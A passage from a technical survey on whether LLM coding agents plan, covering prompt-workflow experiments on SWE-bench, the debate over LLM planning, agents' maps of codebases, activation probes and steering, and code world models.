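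The calendar agent would score about 0.93. It went through every phase in order, but its PPF is 4/5 because it also ran the repository's existing tests, which the standard plan does not mention. One of those tests exposed the broken birthday reminders. The score measures how closely a run resembles the plan, so a sensible departure lowers it as much as a careless one. Liu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise against training agents to maximise the score.

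They ran the agents under eight versions of the prompt.

| Version of the plan | Order in the prompt | Effect on tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | Baseline |
| No plan | None | Falls for all four models |
| No reproduction | Navigate, patch, validate | Falls for all four models |
| No validation | Navigate, reproduce, patch | Falls sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
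| Existing tests added | Standard, with existing tests run first and last | Falls for DeepSeek-V3, barely changes for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Summary added | Standard, then a summary of the changes | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reordered | Navigate, patch, reproduce, validate | Falls moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Reminders | Standard, repeated every five steps | Rises for all four models |

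Even when given the standard plan, the models followed it unevenly. Devstral-small went through all the phases in order but added others. The other three often skipped reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models sometimes started reproducing before they had navigated. Runs that resolved the task tended to follow the plan more closely, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 mini, resolved runs followed it slightly less closely.

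### What remains when the plan is gone

When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the prompt, the agents still followed much of the workflow. Devstral-small mostly navigated, reproduced, patched and validated. GPT-5 mini did the same but usually skipped reproduction. The DeepSeek models largely reduced their work to navigating and patching. Neither the prompt nor SWE-agent imposed an order in these runs, so it must have come from the models.

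Training is the obvious source of an agent's plan, and *Kimi-Dev* offers some direct evidence. It first trained a model on the separate tasks of an Agentless-style pipeline, fixing bugs and writing tests, and then trained it further as an agent that chose its own steps. The early practice made the later training more stable and more efficient. So a model can learn the parts of a repair routine one at a time, while a program controls every step, and then use them when it decides for itself what to do.

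Removing the plan also lowered success, slightly for the two models whose habits already resembled the plan and much more for the DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1's success fell a great deal even though it had followed the plan least faithfully. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can steer an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't follow its steps, and that these models stop too early without one. This fits the finding in the previous section that planning support mainly helps weaker models.

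Overall, agents did worse with a plan that was missing a step than with no plan, most likely because they took the omission as an instruction to skip the step. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. The comparison is less informative for DeepSeek-R1. Dropping the reproduction phase led it to send malformed tool calls in 349 runs until the harness stopped it, but asking for a harmless summary at the end had the same effect in 413 runs, so the failures weren't caused by a fault in the plan.

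The standard plan also sometimes hurt performance. Without it, GPT-5 mini resolved 34 tasks that it had failed with the plan, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Most of these were luck, since the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 when Liu and colleagues repeated the standard runs and kept only the tasks with a consistent outcome. In the remaining cases, the plan had led the agent to write an incorrect reproduction test, and the agent kept revising its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and went straight to a correct patch. Liu and colleagues find this alarming because a model that gets the patch right without testing may have seen the repair before.

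Reminders helped every model and also improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance. A plan given only at the start competes with accumulating file contents and error messages, and repeating it seems to keep the agent out of irrelevant parts of the repository. *XFlow* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing such instructions as a protocol, also warns that prompts alone do not keep an agent to its instructions over a long run. Enforcement raised the score of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Verified from 77.4 to 79.8 per cent, a gain of 12 tasks, but Liu and Han cite larger differences between reruns of an unchanged setup.

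The study also covers SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are harder and less likely to have been in the models' training data. The compliance score averaged 13 per cent lower on these tasks. Agents gave up early on writing reproduction tests and fell back on the repository's existing ones, and the DeepSeek models often cycled between navigating and patching without ever validating. This is what one would expect if the workflow were a memorised routine tied to familiar tasks, but the evidence is thin. The four models failed nearly all of the 266 Python tasks, so the comparison uses only the 31 that at least one of them had resolved with the standard plan. The tasks' greater difficulty could also explain the drop.

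### Adaptation or routine

The result that bears most directly on whether agents plan came from the reordered plan, which told agents to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small wrote the test first anyway. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents put an effective workflow ahead of a prescribed order. Devstral-small may have been planning, if it understood why a test is more useful before the repair, but it could equally have been following a routine that the prompt failed to interrupt.

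Devstral-small's other runs suggest that it follows a routine. It reproduced bugs before patching under the standard plan and with no plan, and it often still wrote reproduction tests when the plan left them out. An agent that does the same thing whatever the instructions and the task is not obviously weighing options.

GPT-5 mini looks more like a planner. On easy bugs, where the issue probably contained enough detail to locate the fault, it often went straight from navigating to patching. On harder ones, it reproduced the bug first. One would expect this from an agent that considers whether a test is worth writing, but a model could also have learned to associate long or puzzling reports with tests without considering whether a test was worthwhile.

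DeepSeek-V3 often patched first when the reordered plan put that step first, but it usually did so without a plan too. Its tally rose from 191 tasks to 196, and the gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues accounted for chance.

The experiment can't distinguish planning from routine because the order that habit favours is also the better one for most bugs. A test that could distinguish them would use tasks where the habitual order is the worse one. Suppose that whenever the calendar program loads a saved file, it also rewrites it, leaving out any entry it could not load. Reproducing the fault on the user's own file would then destroy the missing appointment, so it would be sensible to copy the file before running anything. In a twin version, loading leaves the file unchanged and reproducing first does no harm. Researchers would tell some agents in each version to reproduce the fault immediately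 and others to copy the file first. A planner that had read `storage.py` should override the instruction to reproduce immediately in the version where it does damage, and have no reason to override it in the other. An agent with a fixed routine would behave the same way in both versions, and so would one that simply follows instructions.

The experiment would need many such pairs, equally hard apart from the trap. Only the code should reveal the danger, which should be unusual enough that the agent is unlikely to have learned a ready answer in training. Success would support the behavioural reading of the planning condition and, more weakly, the representational one, but it would not settle the causal reading.

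The study also provides only limited evidence about current agents. In it, DeepSeek-V3 resolved about 38 per cent of the Verified tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 resolves 82 per cent in a harness with only a shell. Liu and colleagues tested no model that strong, and they used only one harness. Stronger models may depart from a bad plan for better reasons, or they may just have better habits.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

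If no language model could plan, that would settle the question about routines. Several researchers defended that view until quite recently, most prominently Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models do "approximate retrieval", producing something close to a plan they have seen before.

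The theoretical part of the case was that a model takes the same time to produce each token whatever the question, while some logical problems take far longer to solve than others, so the model cannot be reasoning them through. The experimental part used problems from automated planning, in which a program gets a formal list of actions, a starting state and a goal, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Performance fell further when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated words, which doesn't change the problem or affect ordinary planning software. The models were no better at checking answers. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to a graph-colouring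 puzzle, the results got worse because it failed to recognise correct ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues attributed reports of success partly to "forgiving" environments, where an agent can ignore how its steps interfere with one another because it can recover from mistakes. A repository is forgiving because an agent can undo a bad edit and run the tests again. They recommended pairing a model that proposes plans with reliable outside programs that check them. A coding agent loosely follows that arrangement, with the tests as a checker, though tests are less reliable than the checkers the paper recommended. Their claim could therefore be true of the model even if the agent as a whole searches for a working repair. Carlsmith's definition allows the whole system to be the planner.

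Later models weakened the claim about the model itself. In September 2024 the same group published *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati 2024), which reported tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The best earlier model had solved 62.6 per cent of 600 small Blocksworld problems, and none had reached 5 per cent when the names were disguised. Without worked examples, o1-preview solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems, 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, and 37.3 per cent when the names were random strings. But it solved only 23.6 per cent of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and when the goal was impossible it usually produced a complete plan anyway. Valmeekam and colleagues described the change as a shift from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. The argument from time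 is also weaker for such models, since they can write more reasoning when a problem is harder.

The strongest reply came a year later. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, some involving hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In results added later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Replacing all the names with random strings lowered Gemini's total to 231 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152. GPT-3.5 had solved none.

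Memory might explain some of this. In its reasoning, Gemini often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, identifying the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, from the pushing of boxes on a grid. Corrêa and colleagues found such recognition in four of the eight domains. In the four that Gemini never recognised, it still lost only 7 of the 141 problems that it had solved with the names intact. Its advantage over conventional planners also varied by domain. The advantage was largest in domains with repetitive sequences of actions, but in Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, Gemini solved 16 problems and the best planner solved 34. In Blocksworld it often used a well-known recipe, putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. Using a known recipe evidently doesn't rule out planning, since the model still had to turn the recipe into a correct sequence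 for new stacks of blocks.

Other results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash alone solved about 97 per cent of the problems in four sets from PlanBench, the benchmark Kambhampati's group designed. Two of the sets were disguised. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6 per cent, with wide variation between sets, and GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in a planning pipeline. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found that accuracy in planning logical proofs collapsed abruptly as the number of steps to look ahead grew, and attributed much of the remaining accuracy to guessing.

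Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a reason why the results disagree. They tested small open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions and found that two abilities explained the pattern of right answers better than one. These were *operational reasoning*, judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change, and *structural enumeration*, judging whether a goal is reachable and what every route to it must pass through. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances on each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90 per cent chance on the first and a 20 per cent chance on the second has an 18 per cent chance of answering correctly.

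Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little effect on structural enumeration. Running the models in OpenCode, with files for tracking visited states and dead ends, also helped little. For seven of the eight models that could use this set-up, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A linear probe on the models' activations classified proposed answers as valid or invalid with 66 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for the models' own judgments. Some of the failures may therefore come from not using information that the model already has. It is not yet known whether frontier models have the same gap.

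The claim that language models cannot plan no longer fits the evidence, at least for the strongest models. The planning results are weaker evidence about coding agents, because in all the problems above, the model starts with a complete description of what each action does. A repository has no such description, so an agent has to work out from the code what its edits will change.

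## What agents know about the codebase they are working in

To predict what an edit will change, an agent needs to know how the files in a repository depend on one another, but it has usually read only a few of them. The calendar agent rewrote `parse_day` without knowing that `birthdays.py` used it, and found out only when a test failed. Such gaps are unavoidable in a project with thousands of files, so it matters whether an agent that has read part of a repository understands the rest well enough to predict the effects of its edits.

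Trajectories alone cannot establish what an agent knows about a codebase. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, Zhuo and Liu (2026) recorded 408 runs in which an agent with read-only access explored real repositories and decided when it understood enough to stop. The records showed where the agent looked and what it treated as evidence, but Zhuo and Liu caution that they are not a direct readout of its internal state. An agent may open `birthdays.py` and overlook the call to `parse_day`, and the list of opened files would be the same if it had noticed the call. Researchers have therefore asked agents to state what they know and looked for that knowledge in the models' activations.

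### Asking for a map

Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, tested what agents can state about a codebase. He wrote a program that generates small Python projects of 27 to 30 modules (files of code). Each project processes data in stages. The projects are new, so no model can have memorised them. The files that hold the stages have neutral names like `mod_a.py`, and a few other files are leftovers that play no part in the processing.

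The agent gets 20 actions. It can list a folder, open a file, search for a phrase, or ask for the short description of one function. A search returns only file names and line numbers, so the agent has to open a file to learn what is in it. After every three actions the harness interrupts and asks for a map of the project, which lists the modules, what each does and how they depend on one another. Drawing the map costs no actions. The projects contain four kinds of dependency:

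- *Imports*, about 67 per cent of the total, where one file names another in an import statement.
- *Calls*, about 17 per cent, where code in one file runs a function in another.
- *Registry links*, about 9 per cent, where a configuration file lists the modules to load and no import statement mentions them.
- *Data flows*, about 7 per cent, where one module's output becomes another's input.

A program that only follows import statements would therefore miss about a third of the dependencies.

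Sapunov scored each map by precision, recall and F1. A listed dependency counts as correct only if both files and the kind of dependency are exactly right. Suppose the calendar program has eight dependencies and an agent lists five, four of them correct. *Precision* is the share of listed dependencies that are correct, 4/5 or 0.8. *Recall* is the share of real dependencies that the agent listed, 4/8 or 0.5. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 0.62 here. An agent can't get a high F1 by listing only a few dependencies. If it lists one, correctly, its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.125 and its F1 is about 0.22.

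For comparison, Sapunov wrote simple explorers that use no language model and extract import statements from the files they open. One starts with the configuration files, one opens files at random, and one follows imports from file to file.

| Explorer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Configuration-first program | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
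| Random program | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Import-following program | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Only GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat every simple program, by 9 or 10 points. Almost every dependency Claude listed was correct, but it left out half of the actual ones. All four Gemini models produced worse maps than the program that opened files at random.

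The two leading models found every registry link, but so did the configuration-first program. The two models found only 15 per cent of the calls, and no model found more than 18 per cent. Claude found none of the data flows, although it had read the file that runs the pipeline. GPT found 31 per cent of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro found half. The calendar agent went wrong because of the same kind of gap as a missed call. But the scores probably overstate how little the models know. A file that imports a function will often call it too, and a map that gives only the import gets no credit for the call. Sapunov checked 40 wrong dependencies in Gemini 2.5 Flash's maps and found that the model had invented only two. In 45 per cent of cases it had mistaken one kind of dependency for another. An agent planning an edit could still use a dependency with the wrong label.

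The wording of the instructions made a large difference too. Under an earlier version, GPT's F1 was 0.56, slightly below the configuration-first program. The maps also had to state the project's design rules, such as a ban on one module importing another directly. Every model scored zero on these rules until Sapunov added explanations and worked examples. Claude then scored 0.78 and GPT 0.74, with lenient matching.

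### Maps that agents lose or write down

Some models left earlier findings out of later maps. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.33 by its ninth action, then lost 12 correct dependencies in a single new map. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the three to five modules it had looked at most recently. Gemini 3.1 Pro built up its map steadily on one project but ended another with no dependencies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest Gemini model tested, never lost a correct dependency. Sapunov suspects that the models that lost findings wrote a new summary each time instead of updating the last one. If so, their maps may have omitted information they still had.

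GPT seems to have relied on its written maps. It scored 0.68 when the harness kept each map in the model's context, 0.54 when it wrote a map only at the end, and 0.46 when it wrote the maps as usual but the harness deleted each one afterwards. The last two scores are below the configuration-first program's 0.58, so GPT's lead over the simple programs depended on being able to reread its maps. On one project, writing out a map exposed gaps, and GPT then opened four more modules. Gemini 2.5 Flash mapped dependencies about equally well with and without its earlier maps.

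Carlsmith allows the model and the harness to count together as the planner, so a map in the context could serve as the planner's model of the world. But most harnesses don't require a map every three actions. Unless it takes notes unprompted, a coding agent in ordinary use may understand the repository at a level closer to GPT's score of 0.54 than to its 0.68.

The harness can also map the codebase for the model. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, reports that the harness in Aider, an open-source tool, parses every file, builds a graph of which files refer to which, and ranks them with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It then gives the model the most relevant parts. Prometheus, another of the 13, stores the repository's structure in a database that the model can query. An agent like this could have detailed information about its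 codebase even if its model had received little of it.

Having to choose which files to open did not lower GPT's score, which was 0.68 when it chose them and 0.67 when Sapunov replayed the same observations and left it nothing to decide. It scored only 0.46 when given the entire project at once, so it apparently benefited from taking in the project gradually. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.70 with everything at once and 0.47 when it explored for itself. Both models would have gained from opening better files, since GPT scored 0.74 and Gemini 0.64 when Sapunov picked the most connected ones for them.

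Sapunov calls these results preliminary. Each model had one run on each of three projects, all in Python and with the same architecture, so the small gap between GPT and Claude is not evidence that one is better. He also tested only how agents build a map. His framework can change the code partway through and check whether the agent updates its beliefs, but he has not yet reported results from that test. Fu and colleagues identify the same problem in repositories shared by several agents, where one agent's beliefs about the code can become outdated without the system detecting it. They know of only one project, SyncMind, that formally measures the gap between an agent's beliefs and the code.

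### Reading the program from the model's activations

A model may write a poor map of a project that it represents accurately, so researchers have also examined models' internals. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports such a study of agents working on real repositories.

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token it processes. The list has 2,048 numbers in the models Silva and colleagues studied. Each layer in turn reads the list and adds to it. Layers pass information to one another through the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for what a model represents.

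The linear probe in this study is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(property holds) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers, w the weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b but not the language model.

Silva and colleagues judge a probe by its *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the program passes its tests than to a randomly chosen moment when it does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading because over 92 per cent of the labels on SWE-bench Verified mark a program that parses. A probe that always predicted "parses" would be right that often but have an AUC of 0.5.

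They ran mini-SWE-agent with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 731 from SWE-bench Pro. Up to ten attempts at each task gave 22,714 trajectories, with a median length of 52 steps. They saved the program after every edit and checked four properties: whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it fails a test it used to pass. They recorded the residual stream at five layers for every fifth token the model wrote, and trained a separate probe for each property and layer. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

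| Property | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Passes all the tests | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Breaks a test that used to pass | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

These are the AUCs at the best layer. When Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels before training, every probe fell to about 0.50. The probes usually worked best in the middle layers, as expected if the model has to compute the property rather than copy it from the input.

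Parsing is an exception. On SWE-bench Pro, which covers several programming languages, Laguna's activations gave an AUC of 0.76 after the first layer, against 0.78 at best. One layer is probably too little computation to determine whether a program compiles, but it may be enough to recognise the programming language, which would help if code fails to compile more often in some languages than in others. The parsing probes also fell to near chance when applied to the other benchmark. The probe for passing all the tests looks better on both counts. For Laguna, its AUC rose from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.73 in the middle. Qwen's probes transferred between the benchmarks with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78, a loss of about 0.05 to 0.06, while Laguna's transferred at about 0.65 and 0.67.

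This supports the representational reading of the planning condition with evidence from agents doing real repairs, which was almost entirely lacking until recently. The evidence covers much less than Sapunov's maps, because a probe that detects whether the tests pass doesn't show whether the model represents which files call which.

### Does the probe see the future?

Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties up to 50 steps ahead, with a separate probe for each distance. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether all the tests would pass started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on Pro, fell to around 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, and then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. They conclude that agents represent programs they have not yet written. They call the distance over which this works the *latent programming horizon* and estimate it at about 25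 steps.

The curve flattens at 25 steps, but on Pro the probe still has some predictive power at 50, with an AUC of about 0.60. On Verified, it is already close to chance at 25. More importantly, several things other than foresight could produce such a curve.

A property's label changes only when the agent edits the program, and the median run has two edits, or one for Qwen on SWE-bench Verified. So the program 25 steps ahead is often the program already on disk. In a hypothetical run of 100 steps, the maximum allowed, with edits at steps 10 and 20, the program stays the same from step 20 onwards. The analysis excludes the last 50 steps of every run so that it tests every distance from the same steps, which leaves steps 1 to 50. For 31 of those steps, a probe that could detect only the present state would predict the state 25 steps ahead as accurately as it detects the present one. Over longer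 distances the agent makes more edits, and the prediction gets worse. Silva and colleagues found this decline, which could occur even if the agent anticipated nothing.

The probe could also be detecting how far the agent has got. Before the first edit, the program is unchanged, so it always fails the benchmark's tests, never has fewer failures than at the start and never breaks anything new. A probe that only detected whether the agent had begun editing would therefore beat chance on three of the four properties. It could also predict later states, since an agent that is still searching for the fault is less likely to have a working repair ten steps later than one that has just reproduced it. Liu and colleagues found that agents tend to go through these phases in a regular order, which should make the phase easy to detect. Leaving out the last 50 steps also gives early phases more weight,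 because a run of 56 steps contributes only its first six. However, Silva and colleagues repeated the analysis up to 15 steps ahead, which keeps nearly all the runs, and the AUC declined similarly.

Some tasks are also harder than others, and a probe might recognise the hard ones. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found this in a simpler setting. Two open-weight models wrote up to ten solutions to each of several hundred programming problems, then judged their own work. The researchers trained probes and other predictors on signals from the judging, and compared the AUC over all solutions with the AUC within a single problem, where differences in difficulty can't help. When trained on one programming language and tested on another, the predictors scored 0.67 to 0.81 overall but only 0.58 to 0.64 within a problem. They also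 transferred between two benchmarks, largely by recognising the problems that the model tends to fail.

Transfer between SWE-bench Verified and Pro therefore doesn't show that Silva's probes track the program. But difficulty can't explain the whole result. It stays the same throughout a run, so it should help predict the program 50 steps ahead at least as much as it helps describe the current one, yet the AUC on Verified drops from 0.77 to 0.52. The remaining explanations for the drop are the current program and the phase of the run, which both change as the agent works. Difficulty probably matters more to the figures for the current program, because those include short, easy runs that the long-range analysis leaves out.

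Shuffling the labels tests none of these explanations, because it destroys any pattern a probe could use, including patterns unrelated to the program. Better controls would give a simple classifier the step number, the number of edits so far and the last test result, then measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used a similar control on an agent moving through a maze. Their readout of how settled the agent was on its next move had a correlation of 0.77 with the true value, but a baseline that used only length reached 0.64.

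The existing data would allow a sharper test. Silva and colleagues have up to ten runs of each task, and some tasks will have both successes and failures. One could compare runs of the same task that have reached the same step without editing the program, and test whether a probe can predict which run's first edit will pass. Task difficulty and the current program would then be the same across the compared runs. An AUC well above 0.5 would be evidence that the agent's state carries information about a repair it has not yet made, though the agent may already have written the repair in its reasoning. A plan written in plain text would still be a plan under Carlsmith's definition, but it would not be latent.

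Even then the probe would predict only one yes-or-no fact about the outcome, and a person may feel confident of fixing a bug before knowing how. The coding study does not show that the activations contain the content of a future edit, such as which function the agent will change. In the game Sokoban, by contrast, researchers cited by Silva and colleagues found that a network encoded the actions it planned to take up to about 50 steps ahead.

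### Does the agent use what the probe finds?

The causal reading requires that the agent act on the information, and Silva and colleagues say their probes do not show this. They suggest testing it in future work by *steering*, in which researchers add a direction to the residual stream while the model works and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

The maze agent shows why one shouldn't assume the answer. Okcu and colleagues tried to change the next move of GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in the maze study by Arghal and colleagues. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random direction of the same size. Replacing the entire state of the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from another decision did so in 20.8 per cent. Appending a sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct worked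 far better. The agent switched to that choice every time if it had been less than 70 per cent confident, and in 62.5 per cent of cases if it had been at least 95 per cent confident. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6 per cent of cases.

The failed edits don't prove the information is unused, since other layers or larger changes might have worked. The maze agent also settled on a move internally about halfway through its reasoning, nearly always before it committed to one in words. In three illustrative failures, however, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

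Steering does work for some choices. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding the difference between two tools' average activations reliably switched which tool a model picked from a menu, and the model then filled in the right arguments for the new tool. Picking from a short list is much simpler than deciding whether a repair is finished. A direction that identifies something well also may not control it. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for meaningful features in a model's activations. Many of the features they chose clearly separated the target text from other text, but only a small fraction reliably changed what the model wrote.

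Researchers have also steered coding agents, but away from bad habits rather than towards correct programs. In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that mark two such habits in long runs. An agent *overthinks* when it keeps reasoning about information it already has, and *overacts* when it calls more tools without taking in the latest results. They could separate both from normal steps with an AUC of about 0.9, and steering against them raised the share of tasks resolved by about five percentage points. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent can differ by that much, but Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, reran the method and also found gains, of 2 to 7 per cent over unsteered runs. So coding agents have internal states that affect how much they think and when they act, but an agent could have these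 states without any representation of the program.

For programs, the nearest evidence comes from the judging experiment, in which the part of a model's internal state that controlled a verdict did not always indicate whether the verdict was correct. Campos and colleagues copied a small part of the residual stream from one judgment into another and trained the method to find the part that carries the verdict with it. In some of gpt-oss-20b's layers, the copied part produced the intended "yes" or "no" in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. But when they used the same part to predict whether the verdict was right, in a programming language not used in training, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.58, which is close to chance. In Qwen3-Coder-30B, the equivalent part controlled the verdict and also carried information about whether it was correct.

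A steering test on a coding agent would therefore have to push the residual stream along the direction for passing tests, just after an edit, and measure whether the agent submits its patch sooner than it does under a random push of the same size. It would also have to check whether the direction distinguishes good repairs from bad ones on the same task. Silva and colleagues have published their trajectories, so others could begin with that check.

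## Whether agents foresee the effects of their actions

The calendar agent repaired the birthday reminders only after a test failed. An agent that had predicted the failure might have ended up with the same patch, but it would have chosen the edit for its expected effects.

The causal reading of the planning condition requires an agent to choose actions because of the results it predicts. An agent that only reacts could follow a rule such as "if a test fails, edit the function named in the error" without representing any future outcome. Making predictions isn't enough if the agent settles on an edit first and then writes "all the tests should pass", because the prediction played no part in the choice. The evidence therefore has to show that agents can forecast the results of their actions and that the forecasts affect what they do.

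### Acting on partial knowledge

The standard mathematical description of this situation is a *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means the agent never sees the whole state. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies this description to coding agents.

- The *state* is everything in the repository and on the machine that runs it, including files the agent has never opened.
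- An *action* is one tool call.
- An *observation* is the text that comes back.
- The *belief* is the probability of each possible state, given everything the agent has done and seen so far.

Suppose that, before testing `is_leap_year`, the calendar agent thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the fault lay in the leap-year rule and a 40 per cent chance that it lay in saving or loading. It would then expect a 60 per cent chance that the function would return `False` for 2028. The function returned `True`, which rules out the leap-year rule and leaves only saving or loading. Later, before editing `parse_day`, the agent might think there was a 50 per cent chance that another file calls the function without a year, and so a 50 per cent chance that the edit would break something. A search would take one step and show whether such a call exists, so an agent that weighed those outcomes would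 search before editing.

An exact belief would be all an agent needed to choose well, but Ge and colleagues point out that nobody can compute or check one for a real repository. An agent doesn't have to form one either, because training can produce a model that goes directly from the record of past steps to the next action without making a forecast. On the pattern-completion account, this is how coding agents work.

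### Learning what code does when it runs

Language models normally learn about code by reading it as text. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) argued in *CWM* that this teaches a model what code looks like but not what it does. The team therefore trained Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model with open weights, partly on records of programs running.

These records are *execution traces*, which list the lines of a program in the order the computer runs them, along with the values of the variables at each point. Suppose a short function counts lost appointments by going through a list of saved dates and adding one for each date missing from the loaded list. If the saved dates are 28 and 29 February and only the 28th was loaded, the trace looks like this.

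| Line executed | What changes |
|---|---|
| `lost = 0` | `lost` is 0 |
| `for day in saved:` | `day` is "02-28" |
| `if day not in loaded:` | nothing |
| `for day in saved:` | `day` is "02-29" |
| `if day not in loaded:` | nothing |
| `lost = lost + 1` | `lost` is 1 |
| `for day in saved:` | nothing, as the list has ended |
| `return lost` | the function returns 1 |

In training, the model received the source code and a starting point and had to predict the rest of the trace, in which the lines of code are the actions and the variables are the observations. The team traced more than 120 million functions on automatically generated inputs, as well as the tests of over 21,000 repositories. It also had another model rewrite many of the traces as plain-language explanations, hoping the knowledge would carry over to other kinds of reasoning.

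The traces do not record global variables or effects outside the program, so they would not show an appointment disappearing from a file on disk. A second dataset partly fills that gap. The team recorded three million runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real repositories, and trained the model to predict the computer's replies as well as the agents' actions. It kept the failed runs because they also show how a computer responds.

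Code World Model scored 94.3 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict what short Python functions will return. This is good evidence that a language model can foresee what a small program will do. The model also resolved 65.8 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it wrote several patches for each and submitted the one it ranked highest. We can't tell from that score how much training on execution traces helped, because the model had also learned from agent runs and from further practice at repairing software.

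The examples of models using foresight are more tentative. In one, the model solved a competition problem, made up some test inputs, predicted the outputs and compared them with the results of running the code. Training had not targeted this behaviour directly. *CWM* presents the example as an early sign of what such models might do, and leaves the question of how to build this reasoning into a coding agent for future work.

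### A learned stand-in for the computer

Code World Model learned to predict as part of its own training, whereas *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models to imitate the environment, so that an agent can practise without running any code. The aim was to avoid setting up thousands of repositories with the exact software each needs. An ordinary program still lists, searches and edits files. When the agent asks to run a program or a test, a language model predicts the output, including any error messages. When the agent submits a patch, another model writes a test report and then decides whether the patch passes.

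Training with these predictions raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resolved from 6.2 to 55.0 per cent. When the second model also chose the best of eight attempts, the share rose to 68.2 per cent. The predicted test results were therefore accurate enough to train another model.

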